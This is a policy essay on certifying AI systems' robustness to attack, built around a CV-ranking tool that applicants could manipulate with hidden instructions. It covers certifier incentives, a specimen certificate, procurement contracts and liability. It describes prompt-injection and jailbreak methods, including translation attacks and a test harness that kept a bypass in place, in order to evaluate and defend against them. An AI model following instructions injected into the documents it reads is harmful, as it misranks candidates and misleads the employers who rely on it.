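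It is harder to show that sellers prefer an easy certifier. Auditors and certificate holders advertise short timetables for AIUC-1. Sigman gives four to eight weeks and Fin gives four to ten, though a fast audit is not necessarily careless. Zeltser reports that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports, and he expects the same pressure on AIUC-1's auditors. A seller with an unusually robust product might prefer a strict certifier, but only if buyers would notice the difference.

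These schemes generate repeat business for certifiers. A certifier that refuses an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may lose three years of audit fees, and one that refuses an AIUC-1 audit may lose yearly renewals. Large certifiers depend less on any one client and have more reputation to lose, but this discourages leniency only if someone can discover it.

The argument depends most on whether buyers can recognise a lax certificate, because the other premises matter much less if they can. At present they mostly can't, since a purchasing department that sees only a trustmark and a date has no attack success rate to compare and may never learn that an applicant manipulated the shortlist. The minority of buyers who obtain the full report and have the skill to read it are in a better position.

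Insurance could make assessors lose money when they misjudge safety. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, so that insurers risk their own capital when they judge a developer's safety. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders defend their business model with a similar argument, saying that AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly and so has no incentive to pass weak ones. Zeltser is still troubled that AIUC writes the standard, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the rating agencies.

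The strength of this defence depends on who bears the losses. A company that pays claims from its own capital has a direct reason to test strictly. One that only arranges policies with another insurer could lose future business, but it would not pay the claims. An insurer would also have little financial reason to worry about an attack that produces few claims, however easy the attack was. For example, if hidden text puts the wrong candidate on a shortlist, the employer may not notice, and the better candidate will probably never know.

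In another overlap of roles, the voice AI company ElevenLabs holds an AIUC-1 certificate and is a technical contributor to the standard. Companies also help write ISO standards that they later follow, and their technical knowledge is useful. But ISO standards go through national bodies and formal votes, while a private company can decide the content of its standard alone.

### Evidence from website seals and pollution audits

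Two good studies outside AI have tested the argument from incentives. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied seals that websites displayed to show they were trustworthy. He compared the certified and uncertified sites in a sample of about half a million, using ratings from a service that automatically checked for unwanted software, spam and similar problems.

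By this measure, 5.4 per cent of sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of uncertified sites, so the seal was slight evidence against a site. Edelman argues that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and that TRUSTe attracted them because it did little to check applicants. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with stricter requirements, were somewhat more trustworthy than average.

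The study was observational, and the ratings measured only some kinds of bad behaviour. It also does not prove that payment causes leniency, because BBBOnline charged the sites it certified too. The comparison suggests that a certifier can keep strict requirements even when sellers pay. For AI certificates, the obvious danger is a scheme with lenient requirements and a well-known badge, which would most attract sellers whose products could not pass a real attack test.

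The second test was an experiment, so it gives much better evidence about cause. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited each year, and they chose and paid the auditor. The researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

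Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits wrongly reported a factory's particulate emissions as below the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings lay just under it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also improved under the new one, so the cause was the system rather than the auditors' character. The factories' pollution fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

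This evidence strongly supports the argument when an auditor measures a definite quantity and nobody checks the reading. It applies less directly to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which produces many judgements and no single number that an auditor could adjust. It applies fairly well to a certificate with a pass mark. If the pass mark allowed 2 per cent of hidden instructions to succeed, a tester who found 3 per cent could stop early, drop the most effective attack or reclassify a doubtful success, much as the Gujarat auditors recorded readings just below the limit.

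### Remedies

The Gujarat experiment tested several measures together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A later experiment by the same four economists in the same state, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), bears on one possible remedy, more frequent surveillance. They doubled the rate of government inspections for some factories and assigned the additional inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves, because they already had a good idea of where to look.

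This suggests that an additional yearly audit for AI certificates would achieve little if it only repeated the same document review. AIUC's quarterly tests are more useful because they examine behaviour, but AIUC is testing a product it certified itself. HITRUST reviews a sample of each assessor's AI findings before it issues a certificate, which provides a check on the assessor but not on HITRUST.

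Independent re-tests are probably the most practical of the Gujarat measures. If an outside laboratory re-tested one in five certified products at random, a certifier that had wrongly passed ten would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them re-tested. This would deter the certifier only if it feared consequences, such as a published correction or the loss of its accreditation. Edelman's untrustworthy sites kept their seals partly because TRUSTe had little reason to check them.

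A language model is harder to re-test than a chimney. Two attack teams can honestly reach different results, so a higher success rate in the re-test would not by itself prove that the certifier was lenient. The laboratory would need to repeat the original attacks on the same product version, with the same number of attempts, and could then try new attacks in a separate test. A large difference when repeating the original attacks would suggest that the report was bad, while a large difference only with the new attacks would suggest that it was out of date.

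Random assignment would remove the seller's choice of auditor, but a voluntary scheme can't easily adopt it alone, because sellers could move to a competing scheme that still let them choose. The AI Act's arrangement for systems that the AI Office assesses comes close, but the provider still pays the assessor.

Buyers could pay for testing themselves without waiting for a law. In its response, AIUC mentions pooled assurance for institutions that depend on the same provider. Twenty employers that use the ranking tool could share the cost of one attack test, choose the tester and receive the full report. The tester's next contract would then depend on the buyers' opinion of its work. Before commissioning the test, the group would need to get the seller's agreement and decide how to handle employers that had not paid but wanted to see the results.

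## What a robustness certificate should state

If twenty employers shared the cost of an attack test, they would have to tell the tester what the report must contain. Each employer wants to know how likely the ranking tool is to fail against the attackers it will face in use. No test measures that directly, so the employer has to infer it from the report, and a hopeful reader will fill any gap with a favourable assumption.

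The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a system for recording evaluations of AI models, treats every absent field as "a claim not made". A busy purchasing department, however, may well assume that the testers tried attacks the report doesn't mention.

### Ten items and the mistakes they prevent

| The certificate should give | Without it, a buyer may wrongly conclude that |
|---|---|
| Exact version and configuration | the result applies to whatever the seller ships today |
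| Intended use | a tool tested on office jobs also works safely for choosing tenants |
| Threat model | the result holds against staff with a login, or against someone with a thousand tries |
| Methods, definition of success, number of attempts | a 1 per cent success rate per attempt puts only one vacancy in a hundred at risk |
| Results with their uncertainty | no successes in 20 attempts means that attacks don't work, although the true rate could be almost 14 per cent |
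| Pass mark and who set it | an authority chose the limit, when the seller did |
| Assessor's access and independence | an outsider with no stake in the result examined everything |
| Attacks not tested | the product resists them |
| Expiry date | the result is as good now as on the day of the test |
| Events that end validity | the certificate still covers the product after an update |

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on the attack itself. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models. One attack, which translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 96 per cent of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. It succeeded in only 2.7 per cent when an answer counted only if another language model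 rated it specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English. A certificate for the ranking tool therefore has to specify whether an attack succeeds when a candidate's score rises or only when she reaches the top five.

The certificate should also list the attack settings the testers tried. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the best single setting of an attack with all its tested settings taken together. The combined coverage was 18 to 33 percentage points higher.

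*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), illustrates why a result should be reported with its uncertainty. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that gets 87 right may not be better.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving a whole system the lowest of four ratings if the assessor lacks adequate access at any stage of the system's lifecycle. This stops sellers from using good ratings elsewhere to hide a weak part. But nearly every product built on another company's model could also get the lowest rating, because the seller can't give the assessor access to the model's training. A plain account of what the assessor could and could not examine would be more useful to an employer.

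### How published proposals compare

Most published proposals concern evaluations of advanced models rather than products like the ranking tool. ISED asks evaluators to report at least the purpose, the method, the tested configuration, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks for the claim under test, the tasks, the tested system with its safeguards, the budget of attempts, time and money, and the techniques used to draw out the result. It also asks evaluators to report how they checked for distortions, such as faulty tasks or a model that recognises the test, which would be a good addition to the methods item.

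OpenAI's list omits the evaluator's funding and independence, which is notable because such reports assess OpenAI's own models. SecureBio, a non-governmental evaluator of biological risks from AI, discloses both. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, accepts no funding that depends on the results, and reports when its access to a model was insufficient.

None of these three proposals requires a pass mark or an expiry date, probably because an evaluation informs somebody else's decision, whereas a certificate states that a product has passed and that buyers can rely on it for a while. Other proposals address both. Levy and Perl make a publicly stated limit the first step of certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that findings state their validity conditions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

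There is less official guidance on attack tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they measure and acknowledge what they exclude, but it does not cover red-team testing.

### A certified model does not make a certified system

An employer may learn little about a ranking tool from a seller's claim that it "uses a certified model", even if the claim is true, because the software around the model determines what an attacker can reach.

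The system prompt, the fixed instructions that the software company gives the model, can affect how well the model resists attack. A model may ignore commands in a CV that is clearly marked as a document but follow them if the hiring tool pastes the CV directly below the system prompt. Retrieval, which lets the tool look up further documents, gives attackers more places to leave text. If the model can send email, an attack can leak data as well as misrank a candidate. Filters can make the product safer than the model alone.

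Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole from one part examined in isolation. Buscemi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their mapping of the AI Act, where red teaming applies to processes and the final product, while checks on confidence scores apply to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that results may depend substantially on the system's configuration and the test setup.

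A certificate should also state what software the attacker used. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, the testers built a program that kept a working bypass in place from one turn of the conversation to the next. The program drew prohibited answers across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed prompts into a chat window could have missed how severe the weakness was.

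A model certificate still has some value as evidence about a component. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) expect protected systems to do better than bare models, and better still when the underlying model is resilient. The expectation is reasonable, but their first results cover only eight openly available models and do not test it.

### A certified version does not cover the next one

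Levy and Perl cite research in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning moved leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. A mathematical certificate is no more durable, because a certified radius applies only to one trained network and retraining produces a different one.

An unchanged product can also become less secure, because attackers learn, so a certificate needs an end date. It also needs a list of events that end it sooner, such as the arrival of a new model, which could happen the day after the test. How long the certificate should last is a matter of judgement. For the ranking tool, one year with a fresh attack test after six months seems defensible, given how quickly people can adapt and share attack text that works.

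Comparing an old certificate with a new one is risky unless the tests match. The average rise in unsafe answers under attack was 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in the current one. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

Product names do not reliably identify model versions. After its tests, the same team found that one model on its list had also helped generate an attack. It had missed the overlap because the model ran under a slightly different name. The team now plans to compare the underlying trained models instead of the names services give them.

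### A specimen for the CV-ranking tool

| Item | SPECIMEN: every name, number and date is invented |
|---|---|
| Product | Ranking Tool 3.2.7, as sold to employers, with all filters on |
| Configuration | Model M, version of 3 November 2026; system prompt 14; text extractor 2.1; no web access, document search or other tools |
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for office jobs from CVs in English or German; a recruiter makes the decision |
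| Threat model | An applicant who wants a top-five place, cannot see the system prompt and can reach the tool only through the upload form. She has one try per vacancy but can copy a text that others have perfected |
| Method | Stage 1: testers who knew the system prompt made up to 100 adaptive attempts on each of 100 vacancies. Stage 2: they tried the best text once on each of 400 other vacancies |
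| Success | A weak candidate reaches the top five, although the same CV without the attack did not in any of five runs. A program compared the ranks |
| Stage 1 result | Success on 0 of 100 vacancies at the first attempt (95% interval 0–4%), on 4 within 10 attempts (1–10%) and on 19 within 100 attempts (12–28%) |
| Stage 2 result | Success on 2 of 400 vacancies, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.1–1.8%). With the defences off: 212 of 400. The laboratory ran this stage once |
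| False alarms | The filter flagged 6 of 2,000 honest CVs, or 0.3% (95% interval 0.1–0.7%) |
| Pass mark | Stage 2 only: the whole interval must lie below 2%. The provider set this limit on 2 December 2026, before the test. Result: pass |
| Assessor | Laboratory L, with access to the full product, system prompt and filter rules, but not to Model M's internals. The provider paid a fixed fee. L holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, but not for this method |
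| Not tested | Instructions inside images; other languages; attacks by recruiters; poisoned training data; theft of the system prompt |
| Dates | Tests: 11–29 January 2027. Valid until 7 February 2028, if L repeats both stages with new attacks by 7 August 2027 |
| Ends sooner if | The model, system prompt, text extractor, filters or document sources change; the tool gains new functions; or an attack within the threat model is found to exceed the pass mark |

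An employer can tell from this that an applicant who copies the best known text has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of success. An applicant who could keep trying would eventually succeed on about one vacancy in five, but the pass mark doesn't cover repeated attempts. A brochure would probably include only the first figure. The intervals account for chance in the choice of vacancies, but not for the possibility that a better attacker would have written a more effective text. The result with the defences off at least confirms that this text was a real threat.

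### Three changes that would void it

If the supplier retires the November version of Model M and the software company moves to its successor, neither result carries over, because both describe how the old model, behind these filters, responded to attacks. The new model may well be better, but the company can't claim that until the laboratory has repeated both stages. If the company's contract automatically gives it the newest version, the certificate could lapse without anyone there noticing.

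One new sentence in the system prompt can do as much damage. For example, the company might tell the model to consider any notes that applicants have left for the recruiter. This would help honest applicants, but the model might also treat hidden instructions as notes. Under the specimen's terms, correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would end the certificate too. That sounds excessive, although research on formatting suggests that nobody can be sure which edits are harmless. A sensible compromise would let the laboratory confirm the certificate after a small edit if the tool passes stage 2 again, which takes only a few hundred automated runs.

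A new document source can make the certificate's threat model wrong even if the measured results remain true. Suppose the tool starts to read the personal websites that applicants link to in their CVs. It may treat the CVs as before, but the threat model assumes that an attacker can reach the tool only through the upload form. Now she can also put instructions on a web page that she controls and can rewrite at any time. If employers can switch the new source off, the certificate could still cover the tool when they do, provided nothing else has changed.

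By contrast, a new colour scheme for the shortlist does not affect the model's inputs or anything an attacker can reach, so the certificate remains valid. Whether any of these changes is also a substantial modification under the Act is a separate legal question.

### Should pass marks be public and fixed?

The provider set the pass mark in the specimen, as the Act allows. Levy and Perl would give that decision to a public authority. They compare the pass mark to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society accepts in return for mobility, and think a developer should not make that kind of choice alone. A common pass mark would also let employers compare two products whose providers both claim a pass.

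Tamponi and colleagues object to uniform requirements because the same error can matter more in one use than in another. A video filter for children should block some harmless films rather than let a harmful one through, and a shop may tolerate false alarms from a system that detects shoplifters. ISED adds that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage people to game them.

Levy and Perl want a limit for each kind of deployment, and Tamponi and colleagues want standards for particular domains. Both could accept a public limit for CV-ranking tools, which weakens the objection about context. They differ mainly on how much choice to leave to the provider. There is a good case for having an authority set the limit, because applicants bear much of the harm and have no say in which tool an employer buys. But the authority would first need to know what failure rate is achievable and how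 much harm each failure does.

Gaming is a more serious problem when the tests are public than when only the pass marks are. Maple and colleagues publish their grade boundaries but keep the attacks secret, so that developers can't train a model to resist those prompts. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, has started a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data. A seller could still repeat a test until the model happened to pass, so the specimen certificate gives the number of runs.

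The MLCommons benchmark mostly grades systems relative to a reference model. A system earns "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is at most half the reference model's, and "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times that rate. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, 0.1 per cent. Relative grades are useful for comparing products, but they don't show whether a product is good enough. If the reference model gave unsafe answers 10 per cent of the time, a system that did so 5 per cent of the time would earn "Very Good" but still exceed a limit of 2 per cent.

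### How much of the results to publish

Supporters of openness want other researchers to be able to repeat a test and find its mistakes. According to Maple and colleagues, the earlier benchmark JailbreakBench required submitted attacks to be released openly. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, their code and the models that judge the answers. They argue that publication would make misuse easier and allow developers to tune their systems to the test. ISED likewise warns that full publication of jailbreak tests would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

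Most proposals would give different readers different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues would publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers. An employer fits none of these groups well, since it needs more information than the public does but has no official role. UK AISI, the British institute that tested GPT-5.5, lists what evaluators should share as an open question.

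Withholding results is harder to justify than withholding attacks. The MLCommons benchmark publishes an overall grade for each model but reports results for particular kinds of harm only as averages across all models. The team's stated reason is that it can't yet give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. For the same reason, it held back figures on child sexual exploitation that child-safety experts had said would be valuable to organisations working in that field. The caution is fair, but it prevents buyers from seeing which model is weakest on the harm that matters most to them.

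The list of untested attacks warns employers about gaps but could also help applicants exploit them. Both can read in the specimen that nobody has tried instructions inside images. But an applicant could easily think of images herself, while an employer who didn't know about the gap would have no reason to ask for a further test. For the ranking tool, it is better to publish the figures, the method and the broad categories of untested attack. The laboratory would keep the working attack texts for authorities and for later re-tests.

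Sellers will want to remove some details as confidential. SecureBio has a workable rule for this. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they may not hide poor performance, and the report must indicate whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

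## Using certificates in purchasing, contracts and liability

A buyer can demand far more evidence of security than the AI Act gives it, if it asks before signing the contract. Suppose a city council wants to use the CV-ranking tool to fill office jobs. It publishes a tender in March 2027, takes delivery in June and decides whether to renew the following spring. The software company offers the specimen certificate, which is based on tests from January 2027.

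The council cannot count on the Act to fill gaps in its contract. The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, and a version already on sale to public authorities by then may not have to meet them until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly.

### What buyers ask for

There is little hard evidence of what buyers demand. A certifier's claim that customers now insist on its badge is weak evidence, because the certifier sells the badge. The most detailed public document is a template, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The Commission wrote it for a network of public buyers and describes it as a working document that does not reflect its official position.

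A template shows what buyers are advised to ask for, but not how many of them ask for it. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion piece published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the clauses as fast becoming a source of good practice for private contracts too. This is a practitioner's impression, but it is plausible because private buyers have few other neutral texts to copy.

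Under Article 11 of the template, the supplier checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process before delivery, much as in internal control under the Act. The template does not require a third-party certificate. Self-assessment suits the ranking tool, but a public buyer of the stadium system would have to add assessment by a notified body where the Act requires it.

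American and British public purchasing rules don't require a robustness certificate either. The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda for federal agencies in April 2025. M-25-22 directs agencies to include terms on data use, vendor lock-in and continued monitoring in AI contracts. M-25-21 requires testing before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, and an agency without access to the model must test by querying the service and observing the answers. This puts a testing duty on the public buyer, whereas the AI Act puts it on the provider.

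British government guidance suggests that public buyers ask bidders whether they use AI to write the bid or deliver the service. For many central government contracts that involve personal data, suppliers also need a Cyber Essentials certificate or an equivalent. Cyber Essentials covers basic controls such as firewalls and software updates, so a certified supplier could still sell a tool that follows every instruction hidden in a CV.

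### From the tender to the acceptance test

The council should first define the attack it fears and choose the certificate later. It might state in its tender that an applicant can copy a text perfected by others, that the attack succeeds if a weak candidate reaches the top five, and that the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the success rate must be below 2 per cent. Sellers can then offer whatever evidence they have. Requiring a particular certificate would exclude robust products that lack it and admit weak products that have it. EU procurement law also generally requires public buyers that ask for a certificate to accept equivalent evidence.

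Suppose one seller sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its management system and contains no attack results, and another sends the specimen. The first seller may still have attack results, so the council can ask it for a test report instead of rejecting it.

The specimen looks much better, but the council still has to compare its scope with the planned use. The laboratory tested CVs in English and German, uploaded one at a time through the seller's form. The council's recruitment portal merges each CV with a covering letter into one file, and many applicants send photographs of paper documents. The certificate lists instructions inside images as untested, and nobody has tested the merged files. The 0.5 per cent success rate therefore doesn't apply to merged files or to instructions inside images, though neither gap shows that the tool is unsafe.

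Article 2 of the template obliges the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment on request, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. It doesn't specify who defines them, so a council that leaves them out of the tender will probably get the supplier's metrics and thresholds.

A local test can be much smaller than the laboratory's if it only needs to find differences. The laboratory could send 50 attacked CVs through the council's portal, using texts that worked when the tool's defences were off. Even if none succeeded, the true success rate could still be up to about 6 per cent, so the test could not prove again that the tool meets the pass mark. But if 10 of the 50 succeeded, the council would know that something in its own set-up, perhaps the merging of files, had weakened the filter. The laboratory should run this test itself so that it doesn't have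 to hand over its working attack texts.

### What the contract should add

| Subject | What the Commission's template provides | What the council should add |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Technical documentation at delivery, including signed test logs and reports | Attack results by version, with the number of attempts |
| Robustness | Measures in Annex H, which contains no figures | Threat model, definition of success and pass mark |
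| Changes | New self-assessment after a substantial modification | Notice before any change to the model, system prompt, filters or document sources |
| Audit | Once per calendar year, or after a substantial modification | An attack test as part of the audit |
| Failure | Correction within a reasonable period, after which the supplier is in default | Suspension of payment and a right to leave |
| Exit | Handover of logs and, on request, data sets | Retention of test records for later claims |

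The first row matters most because it gives the council a file that deployers have no general right to see under the Act. The documentation must also be good enough for a third party to assess compliance, so the council can pass it to a hired specialist.

The robustness clause is much weaker. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls it an "empty shell" because it leaves all the substance to annexes that are blank or nearly blank. Annex H mostly repeats Article 15 of the Act, but it says that technical solutions "may" include measures against AI-specific attacks, whereas the Act requires such measures where appropriate. The Act still applies to any system it covers, but a council that buys before December 2027 would be relying on the template's weaker wording.

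Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement, expects most buyers to fill the annexes with references to standards or with whatever the supplier proposes. He thinks only a few highly skilled buyers could write good requirements, and they hardly need a template. He is right about Annex H, but his conclusion that the clauses add only marginal value seems too harsh. A council with no AI specialist can still hire one to use its rights to documents, local testing and audits. He proposes an independent authority that would authorise public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. This would help small councils but require new legislation.

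The audit clause sensibly lets the council choose any outside auditor and makes the council pay the bill, so the auditor does not depend on the company it inspects. Such dependence was the main fault of the old system in Gujarat. The council also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its trouble, unless the audit finds a breach. This gives the supplier some reason to dispute the findings, but a dispute about the fee doesn't entitle it to stop meeting its obligations.

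The template's indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, so it would not clearly cover the cost of repeating a recruitment round after somebody manipulated a shortlist. When the Commission published the first version in 2023, it warned that the clauses contain no terms on acceptance, payment or liability. The main contract has to supply them. It could make acceptance depend on the local attack test, and require the seller to warrant that the delivered version is the certified one and to report any lapse or suspension of the certificate within, say, five working days.

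Annex H, like Article 15, refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a recruiter with a valid login. The council can remove this doubt by naming its own staff as possible attackers in the contract. The specimen's tests did not include attacks by recruiters, so this would require an additional test, which the seller will probably charge for.

A public buyer should be careful with the Commission's lighter template for AI that is not high-risk. Sanchez-Graells pointed out in 2023 that it had no default terms on conformity assessment, corrective action or audits. A council that wrongly treated the ranking tool as not high-risk could lose these contractual rights as well as the legal ones.

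### The deployer's duties after delivery

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the council's own duties once the high-risk rules apply to the tool. The council must follow the tool's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the tool at the workplace, and tell applicants that the tool helps to make decisions about them. As a public authority, it must also check that the tool is in the EU database and may not use it if it is not.

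Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to obtain a robustness certificate, commission an attack test or examine the seller's reports. A private employer could comply fully without knowing anything about the tool's attack success rate beyond what is in the instructions for use.

Good test evidence nevertheless makes some of the duties easier. A deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and staff who know that hidden text is the main threat can look for it. For example, a council recruiter could compare the extracted text of every shortlisted CV with what a person sees on the page. With five names per vacancy, this would take a few minutes.

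If the council has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. One CV with hidden text, caught by the filter, would hardly trigger this duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a text that gets its author onto every shortlist, because unfair selection does not always violate a fundamental right. The duty would apply more clearly if the attack systematically lowered the ranking of applicants of one sex or ethnic origin. A contract can avoid this uncertainty by requiring each side to report any successful attack to the other.

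The specimen certificate will have expired by the time of renewal in spring 2028, so the council should ask for a new test of the version it would use. If it decides to leave, the template entitles it to the logs the supplier controls. The specific exit clauses don't mention attack records, although the council may need those records if somebody later disputes an appointment.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

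If the council changes the tool, it can lose its certificate and also take on the provider's obligations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer takes on these obligations. One is the change of purpose already described, as when a personnel department uses a general office assistant to rank applicants.

The second is to put one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The council might do this without noticing if its portal presented the ranking tool as the council's own. The article allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently. Including such a term seems prudent, but keeping the seller's name on the product seems safer, because no court has yet decided how far the exception protects a buyer from an authority.

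The third is a substantial modification. Training the tool further on the council's own past appointments, or connecting it to applicants' personal websites, could change how it responds to attacks. The council would then have to carry out a conformity assessment itself. The software company would no longer count as the provider of that version, and the specimen certificate would no longer apply.

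In all three cases, the original provider owes the council the help specified in the July 2026 amendments, such as disclosing known failure modes. For the ranking tool, an honest provider would disclose that in 19 of 100 vacancies, testers succeeded within 100 attempts.

The exception for providers that have ruled out high-risk use fits a general office assistant. It seems unlikely to apply to the ranking tool, which is already high-risk, so the software company probably cannot rely on the exception against a council that rebrands or modifies the product.

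Article 25(4) covers a provider's suppliers. The provider's written agreement with them must specify the help they will give, and that help must be "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". The amended wording expressly names AI models, so the firm that rents out the language model cannot argue that its product is not covered. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements.

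The council is not a party to that agreement but depends on it. During the tender, it can ask whether the agreement exists, how much notice the language-model firm gives before retiring a version, and whether it allows attack testing. A short notice period would be a warning sign, because the software company might have to switch models before anyone could repeat the tests. If the council became the provider, it would need its own written agreements with its suppliers, including the software company.

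### Banks and insurers

Financial buyers have additional duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since January 2025. A bank must examine a technology supplier before signing and include certain security, assistance and termination terms in the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs rights of access, inspection and audit, and an exit plan.

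A CV tool would rarely support such a function, but an AI system that detects payment fraud might. For critical services, the detailed rules under DORA let a bank use a supplier's certificates and audit reports but not rely on them alone over time. This is a sound rule for other buyers too. Supervisors also select some larger institutions that must undergo penetration tests at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers on live systems. DORA doesn't mention adversarial examples or prompt injection, so a bank that wants the testers to attack its fraud model should include this in the agreed scope.

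Insurers may also ask for evidence. Munich Re, which has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018, says it examines a model's performance before offering terms. This is the company's own description of its product. Cover for poor accuracy also does not necessarily extend to deliberate attacks. Some insurers have instead moved towards excluding AI risks. In the United States, standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI has been available for general liability policies since January 2026.

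A buyer should therefore read its policy before assuming it is covered. When an insurer asks about security, the buyer should describe the certificate's scope exactly. If the council wrote that its tool was "certified against attacks", and the loss came from an instruction inside an image, the insurer might refuse to pay because the answer was wrong.

### What a certificate does after an injury

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. It expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. Many summaries say "after 9 December", but a correction of May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December".

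The Directive works only through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by the time of the update, and eight other countries had published bills. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot invoke the Directive directly against a private company.

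An applicant who loses a job because someone else manipulated the ranking tool will usually have no claim under the Directive. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and damage to data not used for professional purposes at all. According to the recitals in the version published by the Council of the European Union, purely economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The Directive protects only natural persons, so the council could not claim either. Both would have to rely on other law, such as contract law for the council or anti-discrimination law for the applicant.

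The Directive matters more for AI that can hurt someone. For example, a manufacturer has a CE marking and a certificate from an outside body for an industrial robot whose AI component stops the arm when a person comes near. A colleague sticks a printed pattern on a worker's jacket as a joke, the camera no longer detects him as a person, and the arm breaks his wrist.

Neither document protects the manufacturer from the claim. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety and, for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The list of defences doesn't include conformity assessment or a CE marking. A manufacturer can escape liability if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect, but no legal requirement caused this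 camera's vulnerability to a printed pattern.

The rule on compliance mainly favours the injured person. If the worker shows that the component did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, the court must presume that it was defective. The Directive does not presume that a compliant product is free of defects. The AI Act's presumption of conformity concerns the Act's own requirements, so it would not settle how safe the worker was entitled to expect the component to be.

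The colleague's joke does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the worker if the product was defective. The recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the worker had stuck the pattern on his own jacket to see what would happen, the court could reduce or refuse his compensation.

A list of untested attacks doesn't remove liability either. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because defectiveness depends on what the public at large may expect. But if the certificate stated that nobody tested printed patterns, the factory that bought the robot could ban patterned clothing or demand another test.

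### Test reports as evidence

The certificate may matter more as evidence, whether for or against the manufacturer. Once the worker has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

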